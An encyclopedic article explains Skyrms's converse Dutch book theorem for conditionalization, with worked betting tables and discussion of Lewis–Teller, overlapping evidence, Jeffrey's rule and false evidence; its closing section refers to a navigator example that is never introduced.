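# Skyrms's converse Dutch book theorem for conditionalization

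## Dutch books over time and the Lewis–Teller theorem

In his converse Dutch book theorem of 1987, Brian Skyrms proved that bets spread over time cannot guarantee a loss to an agent whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who revises them by conditionalization. Under this rule, after learning e, the agent's new degree of belief in A should equal the old probability of "A and e" divided by the old probability of e. David Lewis had shown about fifteen years earlier that, in one kind of learning situation, any other rule allows a guaranteed loss, but his proof left open whether conditionalization does too.

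### Fair prices and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the modern theory of personal probability, tied credences to betting. On de Finetti's approach, an agent's credence in a proposition is the agent's fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow will buy or sell such a bet on rain for 70 cents. This model makes the simplifying assumptions that the agent cares only about money and that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich agent as to a poor one.

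A Dutch book is a finite set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at the time of the offer, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, an essay from about the time of the 1987 theorem, illustrates the idea with a horse race. An agent values a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins at one ounce of gold, and values the same contract on Molly at one ounce too. But the agent values a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins at four ounces. A bettor buys the two single contracts for two ounces and sells the agent the either-horse contract for four. If Stewball or Molly wins, the agent owes a pound on one contract and collects a pound on another. If a different horse wins, nobody owes anything. The agent is two ounces poorer however the race ends. (Skyrms calls the agent "the bookie", since it is the agent who posts the prices. Many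 other writers give that name to the opponent.)

The agent broke the addition law, under which the probability that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Probability theory has two other basic laws: probabilities are never negative, and a tautology has probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to exploit an agent who breaks either law. If an agent prices a one-dollar bet on a tautology at 90 cents, the bettor buys it and is certain to collect the dollar, so the agent loses 10 cents. An agent who sets a negative price pays the bettor to take the bet, and may then owe the bettor a dollar as well.

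De Finetti called credences coherent if no one can make a Dutch book against them. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms (1993) states de Finetti's theorem that credences are coherent if and only if they are finitely additive probabilities, meaning that they obey the three laws above. The theorem combines two claims: credences that break the laws permit a Dutch book, as the recipes just described prove, and credences that obey the laws permit none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the second claim, the converse, to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

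The converse holds because expected values add when the agent's credences are probabilities. A bet at the agent's fair price has an expected value of zero by those credences, so any finite collection of such bets does too. Such a collection cannot lose money in every outcome, because its expected value would then be negative.

The Dutch book argument for obeying the laws of probability would be weak without the converse theorem, which shows that obeying them does avoid Dutch books. Lewis's argument for updating by conditionalization needs a converse for the same reason.

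### Why coherence today leaves tomorrow open

De Finetti's theorem concerns the prices an agent posts at a single time. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in a proposition on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, having learned nothing relevant in between. If the agent's credences on each day satisfy the probability axioms, neither day's prices permit a Dutch book.

Henry Kyburg thought the philosophical interest of personal probability lies in how evidence changes it, so he saw it as a serious gap that nothing in the theory required people to change their credences in one way rather than another. Ian Hacking had earlier called conditionalization the "dynamic assumption of personalism" and argued that no coherence argument for it was possible. Skyrms notes in *Coherence* that Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed the rule but that neither left an explicit coherence argument for it.

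De Finetti did have an argument that comes close. Consider a bet on A that is off unless e turns out true. The agent pays some price x. If e is false, the agent gets x back. If e is true, the bet stands, and pays $1 if A is true. An agent can put together exactly the same deal from two ordinary bets:

- a bet that pays $1 if A and e are both true, at a fair price of P(A and e)
- a bet that pays x if e is false, at a fair price of x times P(not-e)

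The called-off bet and the pair have the same payoffs, so a coherent agent must price them alike:

x = P(A and e) + x · P(not-e)

Since P(not-e) is 1 − P(e), this rearranges to x = P(A and e) / P(e), the usual definition of the conditional probability P(A given e). So the agent's fair price today for the called-off bet must be P(A given e).

De Finetti's argument settles what the agent should pay today for a bet on A that stands only if e is true. Conditionalization is the claim that the agent should pay the same price for a plain bet on A tomorrow, once e has turned out true. Hacking pointed out that de Finetti's argument does not establish this, because it concerns only today's prices.

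### Lewis's learning situation

Lewis supplied the missing argument. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (1999) recalls writing it in 1972 as a course handout, with no thought of publication. He assumed that the argument was well known, but could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it. Paul Teller saw the handout and, with Lewis's permission, presented the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* (Teller 1973). Teller says that the argument is "entirely his [Lewis's]" and takes responsibility only for the presentation and any defects of formulation. The result is therefore called the Lewis–Teller theorem. Lewis published his own version in a volume of collected papers in 1999, with an introduction dated 1997.

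The theorem holds in a particular setting, which Skyrms lays out as a timetable. Today the agent posts fair prices and does business at them. Tomorrow the agent makes an observation. The day after, the agent posts new prices and does business again. The setting has four conditions:

- There are finitely many things the agent might observe, and they form a partition, which means that exactly one of them will turn out true.
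- Each possible observation has a positive probability by the agent's credences today.
- The agent has an updating rule, a function that assigns new credences to each possible observation, and the bettor knows today what it is.
- The bettor never knows more than the agent does, before or after the observation.

The last condition matters because a bettor with inside information, such as which horse has been drugged, can win money even from a coherent agent. That loss reflects the agent's ignorance rather than any incoherence in the agent's beliefs. Armendt, in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, restates Lewis's argument with the same stipulation that the opponent knows no more than the agent and that both know the rule.

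The partition has to be detailed enough that each member captures everything the agent learns. A doctor who receives a test result with a note that the laboratory mixed up some samples should update on both, not on the result alone. Lewis says he published the handout after all because Teller's article had left some readers wondering why the argument calls for conditionalizing on all the new evidence, a question the handout had addressed.

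A Dutch strategy is a plan that guarantees the agent a loss through bets made now and later bets that depend on what the agent observes. It targets the agent's current credences together with the rule for updating them. The theorem is easy to misread as a claim about two sets of credences, the current and the later ones, and Skyrms suggests that this misreading explains much of the scepticism about it, including Hacking's and Kyburg's.

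### The proof

Suppose a doctor is about to read a test result. Let e be the proposition that the test is positive and A the proposition that the patient has the disease. The doctor has credence 0.5 in e, and P(A given e) is 0.8, so P(A and e) is 0.4. After a positive test, conditionalization would set the doctor's credence in A to 0.8, but the doctor's rule sets it to 0.6.

The agent now has two prices for what amounts to the same bet on A, conditional on e. The agent values the called-off bet at 80 cents today, but under the agent's rule, a bet on A will cost 60 cents if the test is positive. A bettor who sells the agent the called-off bet at 80 and buys it back at 60 if e is true makes 20 cents in that case and breaks even if e is false. To make a profit certain, the bettor adds one more bet that gives up part of the gain when e is true in exchange for a gain when e is false.

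Today, then, the agent buys three bets, each at the agent's own fair price:

- $1 if A and e are both true, for $0.40
- $0.80 if e is false, for $0.40
- $0.20 if e is true, for $0.10

If the test is positive, the bettor comes back and buys from the agent a bet that pays $1 if A is true. The agent's credence in A is now 0.6, so the agent sells the bet for $0.60. The table gives the agent's net gain or loss on each transaction.

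| Transaction | e and A | e, not A | not e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $1 if A and e, for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Buy $0.80 if not e, for $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Buy $0.20 if e, for $0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sell $1 if A, for $0.60 (only after e) | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | no sale |
| **Total** | **−$0.10** | **−$0.10** | **−$0.10** |

The agent loses 10 cents whatever happens.

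The same argument works with other numbers. Let q be the credence in A that the rule prescribes after e, let d be the gap P(A given e) − q, and suppose that d is positive. The first two bets together cost P(A given e), by the equation for called-off bets. The third pays d if e is true and costs d · P(e). If e is false, the first two bets return P(A given e), so the agent loses only the price of the third, d · P(e). If e is true, the bet on A that the agent bought today and the one that the agent sells later cancel out. The agent bought at P(A given e) and sold at q, which loses d, but the third bet pays d, so the agent again loses only the price of that bet. The loss is therefore d · P(e) in every outcome, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents. Each observation needs a positive prior probability because the guaranteed loss would be zero if P(e) were zero.

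If the rule sets the credence in A after e higher than P(A | e), the bettor swaps sides on the main bets. Suppose the rule sets it at 0.9. Today the bettor buys the first two bets from the agent for 80 cents in total and sells the agent, for 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if e is true. If e turns out to be true, the bettor then sells the agent a $1 bet on A for 90 cents. The agent loses 5 cents in every case, which is again the gap times P(e).

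The bettor therefore has to know in advance which way the rule departs from conditionalization, in order to know whether to buy or sell. Bas van Fraassen concluded from this that the argument is limited, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If an agent simply arrives at 0.6 after a positive test, without having committed to a rule beforehand, the bettor had no plan that guaranteed a profit. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*, a 2018 blog post, accordingly treats conditionalization as a requirement on plans. It is not irrational for someone to decide between Monday and Tuesday that Monday's credences were biased, and to change them for that reason.

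An agent might also wonder why anyone should accept merely fair bets. Skyrms answers that the bettor can pay the agent a small premium on every transaction. If the premium in the doctor's case is 2 cents, each of the four transactions looks strictly favourable to the agent at the time. The premiums total at most 8 cents, and the agent still loses at least 2 cents overall.

Lewis's recipe assumes that the agent has credences in e and in "A and e", because the bettor needs prices for them. Some agents may lack the concepts to describe their own evidence but still be disposed to respond to it in a fixed way. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* extends Lewis's theorem to these agents with a geometrical proof. It treats the agent's present credences and all the planned ones as a single point in space, and shows how to construct a set of losing bets whenever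 that point falls outside a certain region. An agent with no credence in e avoids such bets only if it is possible to add one, consistently with the agent's other credences, so that the plan amounts to conditionalization.

Neither proof shows that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss. For such an agent the gap d is zero, so the bettor gains nothing from Lewis's strategy, but another strategy might still guarantee a loss. It might combine bets on many propositions with a different set of follow-up bets for each possible observation. If such a strategy existed, every updating rule would permit a sure loss, and Lewis's theorem would give no reason to prefer conditionalization.

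## What Skyrms proved and how the proof works

Skyrms proved that no such strategy exists. The converse theorem concerns the same learning situation as Lewis's and has four hypotheses:

- The agent's credences today obey the three laws of probability.
- The agent will learn which member of a finite partition is true, and each member has a positive probability today.
- On learning that e is true, the agent conditionalizes on e.
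- The bettor makes finitely many bets today and finitely many after the observation, all at the prices the agent posts at the time.

Under these hypotheses, the bettor has no plan that makes the agent lose money in every possible outcome. The bettor may bet on any proposition to which the agent assigns a credence, and may prepare a different set of later bets for each possible observation.

Eddie Yeghiayan's bibliography of Skyrms's writings lists two works from 1987 with similar titles: "Dynamic Coherence", a chapter that came out of a 1985 symposium at the University of Western Ontario, and "Dynamic Coherence and Probability Kinematics", an article in *Philosophy of Science*. The article is the usual source for the converse theorem. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms cites it for the result, and Dmitri Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, specifically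 cites theorem 5 on page 16.

### Moving every bet to today

In Skyrms's 1993 summary, the proof of the converse has two steps. First, any payoffs that a bettor can achieve against a conditionalizer with the help of later bets are also achievable by betting only today. Second, de Finetti's theorem applies to today's bets.

The doctor from the Lewis–Teller example, with P(e) at 0.5 and P(A given e) at 0.8, shows how the first step works. This time the doctor conditionalizes, and so will pay 80 cents for a $1 bet on the disease (A) after a positive test (e). Two trades today have the same effect:

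- buy a bet that pays $1 if A and e are both true, for $0.40
- sell a bet that pays $0.80 if e is true, for $0.40

The sale pays for the purchase, so the doctor spends nothing today. If the test is negative, neither bet pays. If it is positive, the doctor owes 80 cents on the bet sold, and the bet purchased becomes a $1 bet on A.

| Transaction | e and A | e, not A | not e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $1 if A and e, for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
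| Sell $0.80 if e, for $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| **Total for the two trades today** | **+$0.20** | **−$0.80** | **$0** |
| Buy $1 if A, for $0.80 (only after e) | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | no purchase |

The same replacement works for any A and e. The first bet costs P(A and e). The second pays P(A given e) if e is true, so its fair price is P(A given e) · P(e). These two prices are equal by the definition of conditional probability. If the agent sells the later bet instead of buying it, both of today's trades are reversed.

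Replacing every later bet in this way, under every possible observation, converts a whole strategy. If e turns out true, the replacements tied to e have the same payoffs as the later bets the bettor would have made, and the replacements tied to other observations have a net payoff of zero. Since there are finitely many observations and finitely many bets for each, the converted strategy is a finite set of bets at today's fair prices, with the same payoffs as the original. A Dutch strategy against a conditionalizer would therefore become an ordinary Dutch book against the agent's credences today, which de Finetti's theorem rules out.

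### The proof by expected value

A second proof goes straight to expected values. Let X be the agent's net gain from today's bets, and let Y₁ be the net gain from the bets that the bettor will make if e₁ turns out true, Y₂ the gain from those that follow e₂, and so on. By today's credences, the expected value of the whole plan is

E(X) + P(e₁) · E(Y₁ given e₁) + … + P(eₙ) · E(Yₙ given eₙ)

The first term is zero because today's bets are fair. The other terms are zero because a conditionalizer who has learned e₁ prices bets by the credences P(· given e₁), and the bets in Y₁ are fair by those credences. The whole plan therefore has an expected value of zero, so it cannot lose money in every outcome, just like a set of fair bets made at a single time. If the bettor adds premiums to make the bets attractive, the expected value rises above zero and the conclusion still follows.

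Michael Rescorla (2018), in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, uses this method to prove a more general converse, which also covers some kinds of evidence with a prior probability of zero. The crucial step is that if the agent will find a bet fair after the observation, a plan to make that bet after the observation already looks fair today. Rescorla stresses that this holds for conditionalizers but not for others. The doctor whose rule sets the credence in A to 0.6 after a positive test, for example, will then be content to sell a $1 bet on A for 60 cents. By today's credences, the planned sale has a 0.4 probability of losing 40 cents and a 0.1 probability of gaining 60 cents, for an expected loss of 10 cents, which is the amount that Lewis's strategy extracts.

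Both proofs need the restriction to finitely many bets. Suppose an agent is about to learn a whole number, and gives probability 1/2 to its being 1, 1/4 to its being 2, 1/8 to its being 3, and so on. The bettor offers an endless series of bets. On the first, the agent loses $1 if the number is 1 and wins $1 if it is higher. On the second, the agent loses $2 if the number is 2 and wins $2 if it is higher, and the bet is off if the number is 1. Later bets follow the same pattern, with the stakes doubling each time. Each bet is fair, because the number is as likely to be 2, for example, as to be higher than 2. But the agent ends up exactly $1 down whatever the number is. If it is 3, the agent wins $1 and $2 and then loses $4.

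If the bettor stops after any finite number of bets, a high enough number leaves the agent ahead. With infinitely many bets, the expected total need not equal the sum of the bets' expected values. Rescorla reports Vann McGee's result that almost any agent faces such an infinite book if the stakes have no upper limit. Rescorla concludes that these books reveal no defect in the agent, who can reasonably accept each bet alone and refuse the whole collection.

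### Lewis's strategy against a conditionalizer

Suppose the bettor tries the strategy from the Lewis–Teller example on a doctor who conditionalizes. Today's three bets are the same, but after a positive test the doctor's credence in A is 0.8, so the bettor has to pay 80 cents for the bet on A instead of 60.

| Transaction | e and A | e, not A | not e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $1 if A and e, for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
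| Buy $0.80 if not e, for $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Buy $0.20 if e, for $0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sell $1 if A, for $0.80 (only after e) | −$0.20 | +$0.80 | no sale |
| **Total** | **+$0.10** | **+$0.10** | **−$0.10** |

The doctor now gains 10 cents if the test is positive and loses 10 cents if it is negative. The bets on A cancel out, because the doctor buys and sells at the same price. Only the small side bet on e remains, and it is an even bet on the test result. Raising the stake would increase the possible loss and the possible gain equally.

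### What the agent can still lose

The theorem rules out a loss that the bettor can guarantee in advance. A conditionalizer can still lose money on particular bets, as the doctor does above when the test is negative.

A conditionalizer can even end up with a set of bets that is certain to lose. In an example from Gallow, an agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition buys a $1 bet on it for 60 cents. New evidence lowers the credence to 0.4, and the agent pays 60 cents for a $1 bet that the proposition is false. The two bets cost $1.20 together and will return exactly $1. This is not a Dutch strategy, because a bettor who knew only what the agent knew could not have foreseen whether the evidence would raise or lower the credence. If the evidence had raised it to 0.8, the second bet would have cost 20 cents, and the agent would have paid 80 cents in total for a guaranteed $1.

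Someone can be immune to Dutch strategies and still have bad judgement. Suppose a doctor's initial probability that a patient is ill is 0.1 given a positive test and 0.9 given a negative one, so the doctor treats a positive test as strong evidence of health. If the doctor's credences obey the laws of probability and the doctor conditionalizes, no bettor can guarantee a profit. A bettor who understands the test can expect to win a lot of money from the doctor over many patients, but a Dutch strategy requires a guaranteed profit.

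The theorem leaves another gap when a possible outcome has probability zero. Suppose the doctor gives credence 0 to the patient's having some rare disease, although it is possible. The doctor will then pay $1 for a bet that returns $1 if the patient does not have it. The doctor breaks even if the patient does not have the disease and loses the dollar if the patient does. Rescorla calls a set of bets that can lose and can never win a semi-Dutch book. Gallow uses this looser standard, which doesn't require a sure loss, to simplify the presentation. The converse theorem would rule out every semi-Dutch book only if it also assumed that each possible outcome has a positive probability.

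The gap is narrow because the expected-value proof shows slightly more than the theorem requires. If a plan had a positive probability of losing money and zero probability of making any, its expected value would be negative. A conditionalizer is therefore safe from such plans too, and the only one-sided bets left are those whose losses the agent assigns probability zero.

Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that a rational agent should avoid even these, and so should give every possibility positive credence. Rescorla, following Alan Hájek, replies that an agent who is certain that a loss will not occur has no reason to worry about it. Rescorla also notes that Shimony's requirement conflicts with conditionalization, which raises the credence in e to 1 and so lowers the credence in every rival observation to 0.

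### The only safe rule

Skyrms's theorem alone does not favour conditionalization, because it leaves open whether other rules are just as safe. Lewis's theorem shows that they are not. Skyrms combines the two theorems to conclude that, in this learning situation, no Dutch strategy exists against an agent if and only if the agent's credences today are probabilities and the agent's rule is conditionalization.

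The result sorts rules into safe and unsafe ones but doesn't measure how bad the unsafe ones are. A doctor whose rule sets the credence in A to 0.79 after a positive test, when conditionalization requires 0.80, is open to a guaranteed loss of half a cent on each $1 bet, but the doctor who reads the test backwards is not open to any guaranteed loss.

Conditionalization is uniquely safe only for observations that have a positive probability today. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* includes this limit in its norm, which constrains the agent's plan for an observation only if the agent gives that observation a positive credence. An observation with zero probability adds nothing to the expected value of any betting plan, so the agent can plan any response to it without becoming open to a sure loss.

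The comparison also covers only agents who have an updating rule. Skyrms says explicitly that Lewis's proof does not show that anyone must have one. Gallow notes that an agent who picks new credences at random is not open to a Dutch strategy. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2022) says that Lewis's proof does not apply to an agent who updates at random. Suppose that after a positive test the doctor will toss a coin to choose between credences of 0.6 and 0.9 in A. The bettor must place the first bets before the toss. If the bettor prepares for 0.6 and the toss gives 0.9, completing Lewis's strategy gives the doctor a profit of 20 cents.

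Randomness does not always protect the agent. A doctor who chooses at random between 0.6 and 0.7 will end up below 0.8 either way, and the bettor can plan on that. Randomness also doesn't help if the doctor chooses by tossing a coin and will take bets today on how it lands. The result of the toss then counts as part of the evidence, and the doctor's fixed response to each result amounts to a rule.

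To argue from the two theorems that rational agents conditionalize, one therefore has to assume that rational agents follow updating rules. Gallow lists this assumption as a separate premise when setting out the argument for ideally rational agents.

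## The argument about ideal agents and the evidence it assumes

Gallow sets out the argument that leads from the two theorems to a claim about rationality. Call an updating rule exploitable if a bettor has a Dutch strategy against an agent who follows it. When the possible observations form a partition, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every rule other than conditionalization is exploitable.
2. Conditionalization is not exploitable.
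3. Ideally rational agents follow updating rules.
4. Ideally rational agents are not exploitable.
5. Therefore, ideally rational agents conditionalize.

Lewis's theorem supplies premise 1 and Skyrms's supplies premise 2. The other two premises are philosophical claims that no theorem proves. David Christensen, for one, rejects the premise that ideal agents are never exploitable.

The conclusion follows logically even without Skyrms's theorem. If ideal agents follow a rule and are not exploitable, Lewis's theorem leaves conditionalization as the only candidate. But if conditionalization were exploitable too, no agent could meet the standards in both premises 3 and 4, and it would make little sense to call exploitability irrational. Skyrms's theorem rules this out by showing that conditionalization is not exploitable.

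### How the agent values bets

Both theorems assume an agent who values bets by their expected payoff. As Gallow notes, this requires that each dollar is worth the same to the agent, that the agent is not averse to risk, and that taking a bet does not affect whether the proposition bet on is true. The argument therefore cannot show that rational agents must value bets this way. The theorems do not apply, for example, to a risk-averse agent who refuses to pay 40 cents for a bet with an expected payoff of 40 cents.

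The argument also leaves open what an agent should want. Pettigrew (2020) makes clear in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* that money is only a stand-in. The proofs need only some commodity whose value to the agent grows in proportion to the amount.

The values of many goods do not simply add up. In an example from Skyrms, a bet that pays both a sow and a boar may be worth more than two separate bets that pay one animal each. Skyrms therefore measures payoffs in utility, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, with 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Another outcome has utility 0.7, for example, if the agent is indifferent between getting it for sure and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The bets in the proofs then pay in utility, which adds up whatever the agent wants. This scale assumes that the agent ranks gambles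 by expected utility, so someone who doubts that rational agents must do so can still object. Skyrms accepts that the dispute is then about utility theory.

In *The coherence argument against conditionalization*, Hild (1998) replaces the betting condition with a principle about decisions over time, the "Diachronic Sure Thing Principle". This principle does not require utilities to be additive, and it makes the converse theorem easier to prove.

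### Overlapping evidence

The conclusion applies only to observations that form a partition. Gallow gives an example where they do not. An agent is about to enter a room containing an object that is either a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. The agent will either see the object's colour or feel its shape, but not both. A truthful friend who has been inside says, "You will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical."

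These two pieces of evidence overlap, because both are true of a green sphere. Learning that the object is green rules out the blue sphere, and conditionalizing then raises the agent's credence in a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. Learning instead that the object is spherical rules out the green cube, and in that case too, the credence rises to 1/2.

The bettor can exploit this. Beforehand, the bettor buys from the agent, for a third of a dollar, a bet that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere. Afterwards, the bettor sells the same bet back for half a dollar. The payoffs cancel, so the agent loses a sixth of a dollar whatever the object is. The bettor has no inside information and does not need to know which of the two facts the agent learned, because the trades are the same either way.

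Skyrms's proof fails here at the step that replaces later bets with trades made today, because "green" and "spherical" don't form a partition. The trades that replace the purchase that would follow "green" have no net payoff unless the object is green, and the trades for "spherical" have none unless it is spherical. With a partition, only one set of trades could pay off, but both do if the object is a green sphere.

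| Transaction | Green cube | Green sphere | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual purchase after the observation | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Replacement for the purchase after "green" | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Replacement for the purchase after "spherical" | $0 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| **Both replacements together** | **−$0.50** | **+$1.00** | **−$0.50** |

The replacement bets include the agent's gain twice. They have an expected value of zero, as fair bets made today must, but the actual purchase has an expected value of minus a sixth of a dollar.

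Other rules are also safe in this situation. For example, the agent could leave the credence in a green sphere at 1/3 whatever the evidence, or could raise it to 1/2 after "green" and lower it to 0 after "spherical". Gallow uses Skyrms's theorem to prove that such rules are safe. The proof divides the green-sphere possibility into two, one in which the agent learns "green" and one in which the agent learns "spherical". The evidence then forms a partition, and a rule is safe if it amounts to conditionalization for some way of dividing the 1/3 between the two possibilities. An even division gives the rule that keeps the credence at 1/3. Assigning the whole 1/3 to the "green" possibility gives the rule that raises the credence to 1/2 after "green" and lowers it to 0 after "spherical".

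The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The contestant's credence in their own door should stay at 1/3, assuming the host chooses at random when both other doors are empty, because the host would have opened an empty door in any case. Conditionalizing on "the car is not behind that door" would instead raise that credence to 1/2.

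Gallow argues that overlap also undermines the case for conditionalization on a partition. Suppose the friend had said "You will learn either that it is green or that it is blue." That is a partition, so the argument implies that an ideal agent who learns "green" moves to a credence of 1/2. If the friend had said "cubical or spherical", an ideal agent who learns "spherical" would also move to 1/2. On the usual understanding of conditionalization, the new credence depends only on the old credences and the evidence. The same two responses should therefore be right when the friend says "green or spherical", but together they guarantee a loss.

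Anyone who believes that ideal agents are never exploitable must therefore accept that the right response to "green" depends on what else the agent might have learned. This is compatible with conditionalizing only when the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, but not with conditionalization as a general rule for learning from evidence.

### Can ideal agents avoid overlap?

Hild and Miriam Schoenfield accept that the alternatives matter and propose that an agent whose total evidence is e should conditionalize on the fact that e was its total evidence, instead of on e itself. "My total evidence is that it is green" and "my total evidence is that it is spherical" cannot both be true, so they form a partition. If the agent thinks that a green sphere is equally likely to produce either body of evidence, its credence in a green sphere stays at 1/3, which keeps it safe from a Dutch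 book.

Gallow answers that this rule does not fit the case. An agent's total evidence is the strongest proposition that experience entitles the agent to be certain of, and "my total evidence is that it is green" is a stronger claim than "it is green". If the agent is entitled to be certain of the stronger claim, then "it is green" was not the total evidence, and the evidence did not overlap. This is a good objection to the rule as stated, but not to staying at 1/3, because an agent can do that without being certain of anything beyond "green".

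Gallow uses an example from Timothy Williamson to challenge the view that evidence never overlaps because agents can always tell exactly what evidence they have received. Someone glances at a distant, unmarked clock and learns only that the hand lies within a certain range. They also know that their eyesight isn't sharp enough to give them a range whose edge is exactly at the hand's position. If they could tell exactly what range their evidence gave them, they could infer that the hand was not at its edge. They would then have learned more than the range, which contradicts the assumption that they learned only that.

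Lewis avoided the problem by limiting his argument to a "severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence", and by assuming that the possible observations described every course of experience in full detail. Gallow doubts that such a subject sets the standard for anyone else. An ideal observer who looks at the night sky might learn that exactly 1,157 stars are visible, but a person who has not counted them would be irrational to be certain of that number, even if it were right. On this view, Lewis's argument leaves open how an agent should respond to less detailed evidence.

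Overlapping evidence is also common outside contrived examples. An agent who might or might not hear the result of an experiment faces it if hearing nothing is compatible with every result.

### Uncertain evidence

Some experiences do not make an agent certain of anything new. Richard Jeffrey's example was looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight, which may make one colour seem more likely without settling the matter. Jeffrey conditionalization is a rule for such cases. If experience shifts the agent's credences over a partition e₁, …, eₙ, the new credence in A is

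P_new(A) = P(A given e₁) · P_new(e₁) + … + P(A given eₙ) · P_new(eₙ)

Suppose an agent thinks a jellybean is equally likely to be red or green, with a 0.8 chance of being cherry-flavoured if it is red and a 0.1 chance if it is green. The agent's credence in cherry is therefore 0.45. The agent then sees the jellybean in dim light and raises the credence in red to 0.7. Jeffrey conditionalization keeps the 0.8 and the 0.1 fixed, so the credence in cherry rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the agent becomes certain of one colour.

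Lewis's strategy needs a proposition that the agent learns, and an agent who sees a jellybean in dim light learns none. Armendt gave an earlier Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's rule, which assumed that the agent has credences about the shifts themselves. Skyrms avoided that assumption by adding a second observation. The agent posts prices before seeing the jellybean, after seeing it in dim light, and after someone announces its true colour. Skyrms also requires the agent's final credences to depend only on the initial credences and the announced colour. This ensures that the agent only looked at the jellybean in the dim light and did not, for example, taste it.

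Suppose the dim light changes the agent's credence in cherry, given red, from 0.8 to 0.6, and the announcement is then "red". If the agent's final credence in cherry differs from 0.8, the agent has departed from conditionalization between the first prices and the last, and Lewis's strategy works over that period. If it equals 0.8, it differs from 0.6, and Lewis's strategy works between the dim light and the announcement. To be safe over both periods, the agent has to keep the credence in cherry, given red, at 0.8, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

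The second kind of exploitation begins only if the agent has the particular glimpse that produces the 0.6, so before then the agent may face a possible loss but not a guaranteed one. Skyrms reports that the bettor can guarantee a loss if the agent has initial credences about the possible shifts and gives a positive probability to violating Jeffrey's rule.

Skyrms also proved the converse for this two-stage situation, that an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule is open to no Dutch strategy. The proof assumes that the dim light could leave the agent with any credences over the colours, as long as none is zero. Without some such condition, the rule does not always protect the agent. If every possible glimpse would raise the credence in red from 0.5 to at least 0.7, the bettor could buy a $1 bet on red from the agent for 50 cents and sell it back for at least 70.

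Gallow points out that drawing a conclusion about ideal agents from these results requires a further premise. The agent in the argument eventually learns the true colour, but Jeffrey's rule is also supposed to apply when the colour is never announced.

Overlap also causes trouble for Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the agent will get either a dim glimpse of the object in the room, which raises the credence in "green" from 2/3 to 5/6, or a quick touch, which does the same for "spherical". Either way, Jeffrey's rule raises the credence in a green sphere from 1/3 to 5/12, and the bettor can win a twelfth of a dollar from the agent. The agent cannot avoid this loss by conditionalizing on a description of the evidence, because Jeffrey designed the rule for cases where the agent has no such proposition.

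### False evidence

Lewis and Skyrms both assumed that whatever the agent learns is true. But people become certain of falsehoods, and Lewis's strategy can then fail. Suppose the doctor, whose rule sets the credence in A to 0.6 after a positive test, misreads a negative result as positive. The doctor has lost 10 cents on the initial bets and now sells the bettor a $1 bet on A for 60 cents. If the patient is healthy, the doctor ends up 50 cents ahead.

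*An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* proves that a bettor can still guarantee that the agent loses money. Pettigrew explains that the crucial change is to use the same later bets whatever the agent comes to believe. In the doctor's case, the bettor offers 60 cents for a bet on A that is called off unless the test was actually positive. A doctor who is certain that it was positive considers this a fair price, as before. A doctor who is certain that it was negative expects the bet to be called off, and so has no objection to selling it. The doctor now loses 10 cents in every case, even when the doctor misreads the result.

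The converse also holds in this setting. A Dutch strategy here must guarantee a loss whether the agent's new certainties are true or false, so it must guarantee a loss when they are true. By Skyrms's theorem, no strategy can do that to a conditionalizer.

Pettigrew derives both results from a more general theorem. A bettor can guarantee that the agent loses, whether or not the evidence is true, if and only if the agent's current credences are not a weighted average of the credences the agent might adopt later. To derive conditionalization, suppose that the current credences are such an average, and that learning e would make the agent certain of e and certain that every rival observation is false. Then only the credences adopted after learning e contribute to the current credence in e, so their weight must be P(e). For the same reason, P(A and e) must equal P(e) times the credence in A that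 the agent would adopt after learning e. Dividing by P(e) gives the rule.

The theorem also explains the loss in the room example. The agent's credence in a green sphere is 1/3 today and will be 1/2 tomorrow whatever happens, so today's credence is not an average of tomorrow's possible credences.

### Evidence with a prior probability of zero

If the navigator's distance from the landmark can vary continuously, each exact distance normally has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability requires dividing by zero. The outcome at any single distance doesn't affect the expected value of a betting plan, but all the possible distances together have probability 1. Suppose the navigator has credence 0.8 in a hidden reef and plans to lower it to 0.6 whatever the distance. A bettor can sell the navigator a bet that pays $1 if the reef exists for 80 cents, then buy it back for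 60, leaving the navigator with a 20-cent loss.

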